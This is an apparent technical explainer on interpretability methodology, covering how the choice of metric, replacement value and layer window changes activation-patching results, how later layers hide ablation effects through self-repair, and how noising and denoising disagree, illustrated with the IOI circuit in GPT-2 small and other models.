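If only two answers are possible and the logit difference between them is *d*, the right answer has probability 1 / (1 + e^−*d*). A component that raises *d* from 0 to 2 raises this probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while one that raises *d* from 4 to 6 raises it from 0.982 to 0.998. The two effects are equal when measured by logit difference, but the first is about 24 times as large when measured by probability. The first is also much larger when measured by KL divergence, because removing the component produces a divergence of 0.33 in the first case and 0.011 in the second, using natural logarithms.

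Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit difference because components add vectors to the residual stream. A component can therefore easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but not a fixed number of percentage points to a probability.

Measuring probability can also miss components that hurt the right answer. After the token swap, GPT-2 small gives the original answer a probability of only about 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected because the cut-off for harmful heads was −0.027, although logit difference detected it. Noise leaves that answer at 0.13, so harmful heads can lower it by more. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative name mover was detected.

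The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion about where a fact is processed. In the GPT-2 XL experiments, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of patching at the last subject token and divided the sum by the total for the middle subject tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 on probability but 0.77 on logit difference, where the middle tokens had the larger total. With token swaps, the last token had the larger total on both metrics, with ratios of 4.33 on probability and 1.22 on logit difference.

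Logit difference can also mislead. It can rise because the right answer gained or because the wrong answer lost, and a patch that breaks the model can cause the second. In the TransformerLens prompts from earlier, the corrupted run had a logit difference of −3.20, which was 6.54 below the clean run's. A patch that left the model with no preference between the names would bring the difference to 0 and give a patching score of 3.20 / 6.54 = 0.49, without restoring any information about who gave the bag. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the individual answers as well as their difference.

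Accuracy is an even simpler metric, but it misses any change too small to alter the top answer. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found that GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on a set of addition problems and 99.5% on a copying task. No ablation can lower the addition score, and with the copying score so close to its maximum, a head can lose much of its influence without changing an answer. Ablation still changed the log probability of the correct answer on both tasks.

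Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several metrics, since each additional one takes almost no extra compute once the model has run. Agreement among metrics is stronger evidence than any one alone, and when they conflict, the two researchers trust logit difference most. Accuracy is more useful at the end of a study, for testing whether a proposed circuit can do the task.

### Patching several layers at once

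The clear peak in the factual recall experiments also depended on patching several layers together. When Zhang and Nanda patched one MLP layer at a time, they found a weak peak or none in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL.

They compared the effect of patching a window of adjacent layers at once with the sum of the effects of patching each layer separately. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and measured the effect by probability, as the original study did, the peak effect from joint patching was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest two explanations. Patching a whole window stops corrupted information from passing between its layers, and several layers may together produce a boost that none can produce alone.

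Measuring effects in probability could also inflate the joint effect of patching several layers, even if the layers don't interact. Suppose there are two possible answers and three layers that each add 1 to a logit difference of −3. Patching any one layer raises the right answer's probability from 0.047 to 0.119, so the three separate effects add up to 0.22. Patching all three brings the logit difference to 0 and the probability to 0.50, a gain of 0.45. The joint effect is about twice the sum of the separate effects, although each layer adds the same amount to the logit difference in both cases. This inflation can't fully explain the GPT-2 XL results, because joint patching typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects across the combinations of score, corruption and window size.

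A peak from window patching therefore reflects the combined effect of the layers in the window and does not locate a fact in the centre layer. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and widening the window only if the single-layer effects are small.

### Six choices in testing a circuit

A test of a whole circuit involves even more decisions. Miller and colleagues identify six, apart from the score:

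| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLP layers, neurons or learned features |
| What to replace | Components, single connections or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resampled activation or noise |
| Token positions | All positions or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one |
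| Set to replace | The circuit or everything outside it |

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Their main case is the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% by replacing whole heads outside the circuit with averages, at specified token positions. But they had described the circuit as a set of connections, and keeping two heads intact also keeps any connection between them, including those the circuit diagram leaves out. When Miller and colleagues replaced the connections outside the circuit instead, the median score rose well above 100%. A faithful circuit should match the full model, which corresponds to a score of 100%, so the higher score is not an improvement.

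Replacing activations with resampled values also gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. The difference was statistically significant when replacing whole heads but not when replacing connections. Ignoring token positions lowered the score. Sentences that mention the giver first ("John and Mary ... John") scored higher than those that mention the giver second. The score rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations.

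Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on their circuit.

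Percentages for single prompts also become very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. An average of 87% can therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on some sentences and fails on others.

Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. For the Python documentation circuit, replacing connections with averages gave much better scores than resampling them. For a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, accuracy dropped to 0% when resampling was used instead of averages. Replacing every component with its average leaves accuracy roughly at chance, about 33% for three sports, but resampled activations come from an athlete in a different sport, so they push the model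 towards a wrong answer. The original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit, and the 0% does not refute that narrower claim.

### When different choices define different tasks

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the machinery for predicting that a name comes next. If they only want to study how the model then picks the right name, they should replace activations with average activations over similar sentences. The two methods can therefore produce different circuits without contradicting each other.

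*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the alternative prompt for every example so that competing methods are tested on the same task. It also splits faithfulness into two measures, because researchers had used the word for different goals. One is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and the other is higher for circuits that behave like the full model. If removing a negative name mover raises a circuit's score from 100% of the model's logit difference to 120%, the circuit does better on the first measure and worse on the second.

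This reply explains many disagreements, but it holds only if someone can say what the two tasks are. That is easy for the sports circuit, where one test surrounds the circuit with neutral activations and the other with misleading ones. It is hard to describe a task that requires averaging over seven prompts rather than a hundred, so a result that depends on that number is fragile. Noise has a similar problem. Researchers use it to study normal recall, and few want to know how a model copes with a garbled name. If the noise disrupts the mechanism they care about, the answer is wrong for their purpose.

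A test can also give a misleading result if it doesn't match the claim. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits for copying a sequence in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept every outgoing connection from the circuit's components, instead of only the connections the search had selected, apparent accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points. A researcher who publishes a diagram of connections is making a claim about those connections, but the looser test also includes connections that aren't in the diagram.

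Errors in the code sometimes change the result too. To zero a head in GPT-2, the experimenter must zero its output before the output matrix mixes the heads in that layer. Huang audited an existing program that zeroed a slice of the numbers after the mixing, which removes part of every head's contribution. A paper would describe both this version and the corrected one as "zero ablation of head *h*", but their effects across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

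### Retests on newer models

Several recent studies found that the replacement value made less difference than older results might suggest. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated whole circuits in five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Across pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.86. But they found the circuits once and varied the replacement value only in the final test, so the result doesn't show that the two methods would select the same components.

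*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar agreement for five heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing them lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer was the most important for factual recall whether activations were swapped, zeroed or averaged, though the size of the effect varied. This was an easy case because that layer has a large influence in GPT-2 whatever the task.

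The choice of corrupted input has a similar effect in protein models. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering protein sequences when searching for the circuit that detects repeats in ESM-3. One method replaced amino acids according to BLOSUM, a standard table of how readily they substitute for one another in evolution. Most components of the circuits it produced also appeared in the circuits from the other three methods, which added more components to this shared core.

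Components with large effects tend to show up whichever method is used, but it is less certain exactly how large an effect is or which borderline components belong to a circuit. One exception comes from early tests on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in these tests. The researchers used zero ablation instead, and treated a large drop as evidence only that the model needs those heads when the alternative is to turn them off completely.

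## How later layers hide the effect of an ablation

Ablating a component changes the residual stream that every later layer receives, whichever replacement value the experimenter picks. The outputs of some of those layers then change too, which often offsets part of the lost contribution. Researchers call this self-repair, and it can make an ablation look almost harmless even when the component was contributing a lot.

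Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing what the output lost with what the component stopped writing:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. Ablating it brings that direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If later layers didn't react, the logit would also fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model made up three fifths of the loss.

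The measured repair is a net figure, so if some later components add 0.7 in response and others that relied on the head lose 0.4, it is again 0.3. It can also be negative. If removing an early head with no direct effect lowers the logit by 2, the formula gives −2. When the head's direct effect was positive, Rushing and Nanda call such a loss downstream breakage. The measure therefore works best for late heads, which mostly write straight to the output.

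### Whole layers in Chinchilla

The first broad evidence came from *The Hydra Effect*, in which McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they measured the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit fell after resample ablation of the layer. Results varied widely from one replacement to another, so they averaged over activations from 15 alternative prompts.

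McGrath's group expected the loss from an ablation to be at least as large as the ablated layer's direct effect, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. The loss was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, they recalculated every layer's direct effect after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. The late MLP layers also offset the loss. Many of them lower the top answer's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

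Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. They were also nearly proportional to the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later response explained 92% of the variation. The slope was below 1 at every layer past the thirteenth, so ablating those layers still did some damage. Attention layers supplied most of the response to early ablations, but by layer 23 MLP layers supplied almost all of it.

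### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing an entire layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text from The Pile, a large training dataset. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, and fewer for others such as Llama 7B. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many later heads showed self-repair in every model family.

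Repair varied greatly around these averages, even for the same head from one token to the next. It was usually partial, but sometimes it exceeded the head's whole direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the logit of the right token. One head in Pythia-410M showed no clear relation between its direct effect on a token and the loss from ablating it. Removing single heads didn't give cleaner results than removing layers, though Rushing and Nanda had thought it might. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation score by assuming that a fixed 70% of the effect is missing.

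Some of the heads that showed repair were in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Pythia models run the attention and MLP parts of a layer in parallel, so no other head or MLP receives the output of these heads. Only the final normalisation could have offset their loss.

### Repair through normalisation

Let S be the final normalisation's divisor before the ablation and S′ its divisor afterwards. For a head whose output goes only to the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive:

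change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the original logit is 15, and the direct effect changes by −0.5:

0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

Removing the head's entire contribution lowers the logit by less than half of that contribution, because the model then divides everything else in the residual stream by a slightly smaller number. The other components still write the same outputs.

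The divisor tends to shrink because a head that supports the right answer usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing its output shortens the stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, again using the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token, which is another reason to distrust zero ablation.

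Across many layers, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication, because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to stop extreme values from dominating. In some places they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For the head in the opening example, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, or half of the repair, while 30% of the repair is 0.09.

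The size of this effect also depends on the metric. The first term in the formula scales with the original score, and a logit difference is usually much smaller than a single logit. On the milk sentence from earlier, the logit difference was 2.74. With the same ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect of 0.5 on that difference, normalisation restores only 0.05, and the difference falls by 0.46. Two studies using different metrics can therefore report very different amounts of normalisation repair for the same ablation.

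The softmax inside an attention head can also hide the effect of an ablation passively, as *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains. Suppose two positions hold the same value vector and each has a weight of 0.45, while a third position has the remaining 0.10. Blocking one of the matching positions raises the other's weight to 0.82, so the head still gets most of the same information. Measuring how much the head relied on that information requires blocking both positions.

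### Neurons and heads that subtract

Late MLP layers hide the effect differently, by easing their suppression. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, and a neuron in a later MLP layer reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. The head's direct effect is 1.0, but its net contribution is only 0.3. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula then gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

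Rushing and Nanda call these erasure neurons. A few of them often account for a large share of the repair. Each MLP layer in Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, yet a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. That neuron varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where the chosen head showed the most repair, so a list of erasure neurons from one prompt does not reliably identify those for another. Many other neurons also changed slightly, in directions that partly cancelled out.

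Some attention heads, called copy-suppression heads, also lower the logit of a token that earlier heads have promoted. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit are of this type. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL with the largest direct effects among those that retrieve the right name. Later changes restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32, other heads and MLP layers 0.51, and normalisation about 0.14. Normalisation's share is small, as the formula implies it should be when the score is a logit difference.

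### Is anything being repaired?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later layers' response to an ablation mostly comes from opposition already present in the intact model. The term "self-repair" suggests instead that a spare part switches on when another fails.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' output, the researchers moved it in steps from its normal value to its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. If a later component were a spare that switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it always pushes back in proportion to the signal, the contribution should follow a straight line:

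contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the signal

A negative slope means the component helps more as the signal gets weaker. Of 81 later components (mostly individual neurons), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two strengths left out of the fit, explaining 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model.

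This is good evidence against a switch, at least on this task. The relation may not be exactly linear, since another smooth curve could look straight over such a short range. The researchers also chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold more widely. They found a similar pattern on IOI in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes.

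This result may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Resample ablation can slightly weaken the signal, remove it, or reverse it, depending on the text that supplies the replacement. If later components respond in proportion to the change, the amount of repair will vary with the replacement even though the model behaves consistently.

Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation in the cases they checked. This is consistent with the earlier 30% because they scored the difference between two groups of logits, and they swapped activations instead of deleting them, so the residual stream was less likely to shrink. They still recommend controlling for normalisation in experiments that delete a component.

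Models contain a lot of opposition to the predicted token that an ablation could reduce. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up every contribution to that token's logit in 18 models and found that the contributions against it totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Much of this opposition probably has nothing to do with any particular head, because Oskin attributes it to how the model carries and organises information in the residual stream.

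### Why training produces it

Self-repair seems wasteful, since nobody ablates a model during normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that sets activations to zero at random and so favors networks with backup components. But McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair in Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor redundancy in the same way, but they did not test this.

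Rushing and Nanda favour the idea of iterative inference, in which many layers each reduce the error remaining in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. If one head doesn't do a job, the stream still carries the signal that the job is needed, and a later head can act on it. As evidence, they found that IOI backup heads begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They also found that some heads write less when an experimenter adds the heads' own output to their input. However, previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to show self-repair, so the idea probably doesn't cover every kind of head.

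Results from newer models give some support to the idea of successive corrections. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. Scaling up a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and scaling it down weakened the opposition. Removing a layer's output would therefore remove much of the correction too.

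This pattern appeared gradually during OLMo 7B's pretraining, missing 5% of the way through and visible at 21%. Patrawala and colleagues think that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes the wrong ones, though they haven't tested this directly. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't be the only cause of self-repair.

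Further training on a task can also strengthen self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of head 9.9 increased steadily for a while during fine-tuning on IOI sentences. This, together with the evidence on normalisation and erasure, makes it likely that much self-repair is a by-product of how models normally compute, and that training never selected for robustness to missing parts.

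### Freezing the later layers

Experimenters can stop later components from hiding an ablation's effect by freezing them. They save the later components' outputs from a clean run, then hold them at those values while ablating the earlier component. If they freeze everything, including the normalisation divisor, only the direct effect remains. They can also freeze just a few components to see how much of the repair depended on them.

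In each of six Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues removed name-retrieving heads with a combined direct effect of roughly 0.8 on the logit difference. They then repeated the ablation while holding two copy-suppression heads and the main responding heads at their clean outputs.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with later heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
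| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative fall means the model's preference for the right name grew. In the three smallest models, an ordinary ablation would therefore make these heads look useless or slightly harmful, but freezing the later heads reveals a clear loss in all three. The larger models compensated for less of the damage but still had protective heads, since freezing only the main responding heads in the 12-billion-parameter model increased the loss by 0.30.

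The gap between the last two columns suggests that the frozen heads matter to the repair, but the last column is not a corrected version of the one before it. With the heads frozen, the loss was twice the direct effect removed at 2.8 billion parameters, and well below the direct effect at 1.4 billion. The other components could still react, both to the ablation and to the frozen heads. Each frozen head also kept the output it had in the intact model, which may not suit the damaged one.

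Rushing and Nanda recommend a milder correction, freezing only the normalisation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. To find the known backup heads, they ranked heads by how much their importance increased after the name movers were removed. The ranking scored 0.941 without the correction and 0.983 with it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score improved because heads that had only appeared to become more important dropped down the list.

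Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding zero ablation, or using path patching so that the change reaches only chosen components. None of these choices is right for every study. Someone who wants to know how a model will perform after losing a head should let the later layers react, because the deployed model would react too. Gupta and colleagues found that the later layers' reaction matters even when the heads keep working. When they crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, the heads' direct effect fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

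### What a small ablation effect means

A small ablation effect shows only that the model can do without the component under that particular replacement, and the component may still do a lot in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues also warn that more important components may be more robust to ablation. If so, inferring from a small effect that a component is unimportant would be misleading for the components researchers care about most.

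Researchers can catch many of these cases by comparing the ablation effect with the direct effect. If both are close to zero, self-repair of a direct contribution is unlikely, although a component that works only through later layers could still have a backup. If the direct effect is large and the ablation effect is small, researchers should look for changes in later layers before ruling out the component.

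Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit searches, since repair is usually incomplete and the most important components tend to have much larger effects than the rest. Searches are less reliable for components near the cut-off. For example, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a repair of 0.3 gets an ablation score of 0.2, which puts it below a head with a direct effect of 0.25 and no repair. A search with a cut-off between 0.2 and 0.25 would keep the weaker head and discard the stronger one.

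## Why a component's effect depends on the rest of the model

Self-repair is one example of how a head's importance depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Noising tests a head while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, and denoising tests it while the rest processes the corrupted one. The same head can therefore rank near the top in one experiment and near the bottom in the other without a mistake in either.

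### OR and AND structures

In a hypothetical model, two parts, A and B, carry the information that distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one. The model scores 1 if it produces the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

In an OR structure, either part, A or B, is enough. Denoising A raises the score from 0 to 1, but noising A leaves it at 1 because B is still clean. In an AND structure, the model needs both parts. Denoising A leaves the score at 0 because B is still corrupted, while noising A lowers it from 1 to 0.

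The interaction term measures this disagreement using four runs:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect = (clean − A noised) − (A denoised − corrupted)

| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A denoised | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A noised | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoising effect | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noising effect | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

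In the last column, each part adds half a point whatever the other one does, so the two tests agree.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that in real models, parallel components such as backup heads form OR structures, and components in series form AND structures. They give an invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its activation from the original prompt already includes the effect of the head's output. Someone who used only denoising would find the neuron and miss the head.

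*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that the OR case is an old problem in philosophy. On an account of causation that goes back to David Hume, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. When two causes are each sufficient, removing either one alone changes nothing, so this test misses both. Removing a model's components one at a time misses redundant components for the same reason.

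In an OR structure, where either of two connections, A or B, is enough, the circuit found can also depend on the order in which the search tests them. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers searches that noise connections one by one and permanently discard any that don't seem to matter. If such a search tests A first, it discards A because B still works, then keeps B because the model now depends on it. If it tests B first, it discards B and keeps A. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but each leaves out half of the mechanism.

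### The bypass around every component

In a transformer, every component has a bypass. A head adds its output to the residual stream, but everything already in the stream continues past the head, as do the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Patching the head changes its output but not the bypass. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two interact whenever later layers respond to them non-additively. Softmax, MLP layers and normalisation all make that likely.

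To see how the interaction arises, suppose the later layers square the single number they receive. Switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt raises the head's output from 0 to 1 and the bypass's from 0 to 2.

- Corrupted run: 0² = 0
- Head denoised: 1² = 1
- Head noised: 2² = 4
- Clean run: 3² = 9

The denoising effect is 1, the noising effect is 5, and the interaction is 4. Of the total gap of 9 points, the head alone accounts for 1, the bypass alone for 4, and the remaining 4 appear only when both change. If the later layers tripled their input instead, the four scores would be 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the interaction would be 0.

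Vaidyanathan's group proved the general version of this:

interaction = change in component × average curvature of later layers × change in bypass

In the squaring example, the second derivative is 2, so the formula gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. In a real model, the two changes are vectors and the curvature is a matrix of second derivatives. The formula implies that the interaction shrinks if the two prompts produce similar activations. To test this, the researchers gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

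Papers use different names for these effects. Judea Pearl introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001, and his definition corresponds to the denoising effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention in which the term means the noising effect, and they call the denoising effect the "pure indirect effect". Two papers can therefore report different natural indirect effects for the same head only because they define the term differently.

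### How often the two rankings disagree

The same researchers ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect, then calculated the rank correlation between the two.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names are swapped | 0.919 |
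| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

In larger models the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for greater-than (GPT-2 XL). Most heads probably have little effect on either task, so some of this disagreement may come only from heads with scores near zero changing order. But important heads also change rank, as the IOI circuit shows.

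Vaidyanathan's group attribute the pattern to how similar the two prompts are. That fits the formula, but how far the activations move matters more than how much the text changes. The greater-than prompts differ only in the last two digits of a year, yet their rankings disagree about as much as those for IOI prompts with three new names.

The compiled Tracr models that researchers use to check circuit-finding methods have almost no interactions. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation combines the patched component's output with something else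 that the corrupted input changed, for example by comparing two counts. A perfect score on most of these models is therefore weak evidence that a method would handle interactions well in a real language model.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan's group studied GPT-2 small more closely, using 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair had the same wording as the clean one but used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table shows the effects of six of the model's 144 heads, measured in logit difference.

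| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

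A researcher who only used noising would conclude that name mover 9.6 is one of the most harmful heads in the model. With denoising alone, they would conclude that head 8.6 does nothing, although noising it does more damage than noising any other head.

These results make sense given what the heads do. The saved output of a name mover already favours "Mary", so adding it to the corrupted run raises the logit difference directly. Removing it from the clean run has a much smaller effect, because the rest of the model offsets most of the loss. An induction head instead passes on information about which name occurs twice. The corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so even with this information restored, the name movers have no useful name to copy.

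Noising and denoising therefore miss different heads. A circuit made of the top 26 heads by noising effect would include all nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, while the top 26 by denoising effect would include only 5.5 of them. But the four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising effect, and between 15th and 128th by noising effect.

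More similar prompts make the interaction smaller but can also hide part of the circuit. When the researchers swapped the two names instead of replacing all three, the two rankings nearly agreed, but none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising. This is presumably because the swap leaves the repeated name in the same position, and these heads mainly pass on position.

### Ablating several heads at once

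Tests of a whole circuit ablate many heads together, and those heads can interact with one another. Vaidyanathan's group call this part of the result the cross-interaction. For two components or groups, A and B:

joint noising effect = noising effect of A + noising effect of B + cross-interaction

In the OR model, noising A or B alone doesn't change the output, but noising both lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1. In the AND model, noising either one lowers the output by 1 and noising both still lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. The interaction term has the opposite sign in each model, which makes the two easy to confuse.

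On the greater-than task, ablating the second MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates their combined effect.

The result for the IOI circuit is stranger. Ablating its 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating just the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers it by 1.44, and the cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. The numbers add up, apart from rounding:

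4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67

The outside heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. If the intact model's average was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, ablating the circuit leaves the logit difference at about −1.2, a preference for "John", and ablating every head leaves close to no preference. The 4.75 drop from ablating the circuit therefore includes the outside heads' push towards the wrong name as well as the loss of the circuit's own contribution. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the difference in the averages doesn't come from a few unusual pairs.

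### Are the backup heads really backups?

A backup head for the name movers should matter more when the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan's group tested this by noising each of the eight supposed backup heads, once with the three name movers intact and once with all three ablated.

Some heads behaved as expected. The noising effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 hardly changed, with cross-interactions of no more than 0.02 in either direction. These three are among the four heads that most resemble name movers, and they may be weaker name movers that do the same job all the time.

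This is plausible because of how Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads. After removing the name movers, they took the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they call arbitrary. A head could exceed that threshold without having changed in response to the removal.

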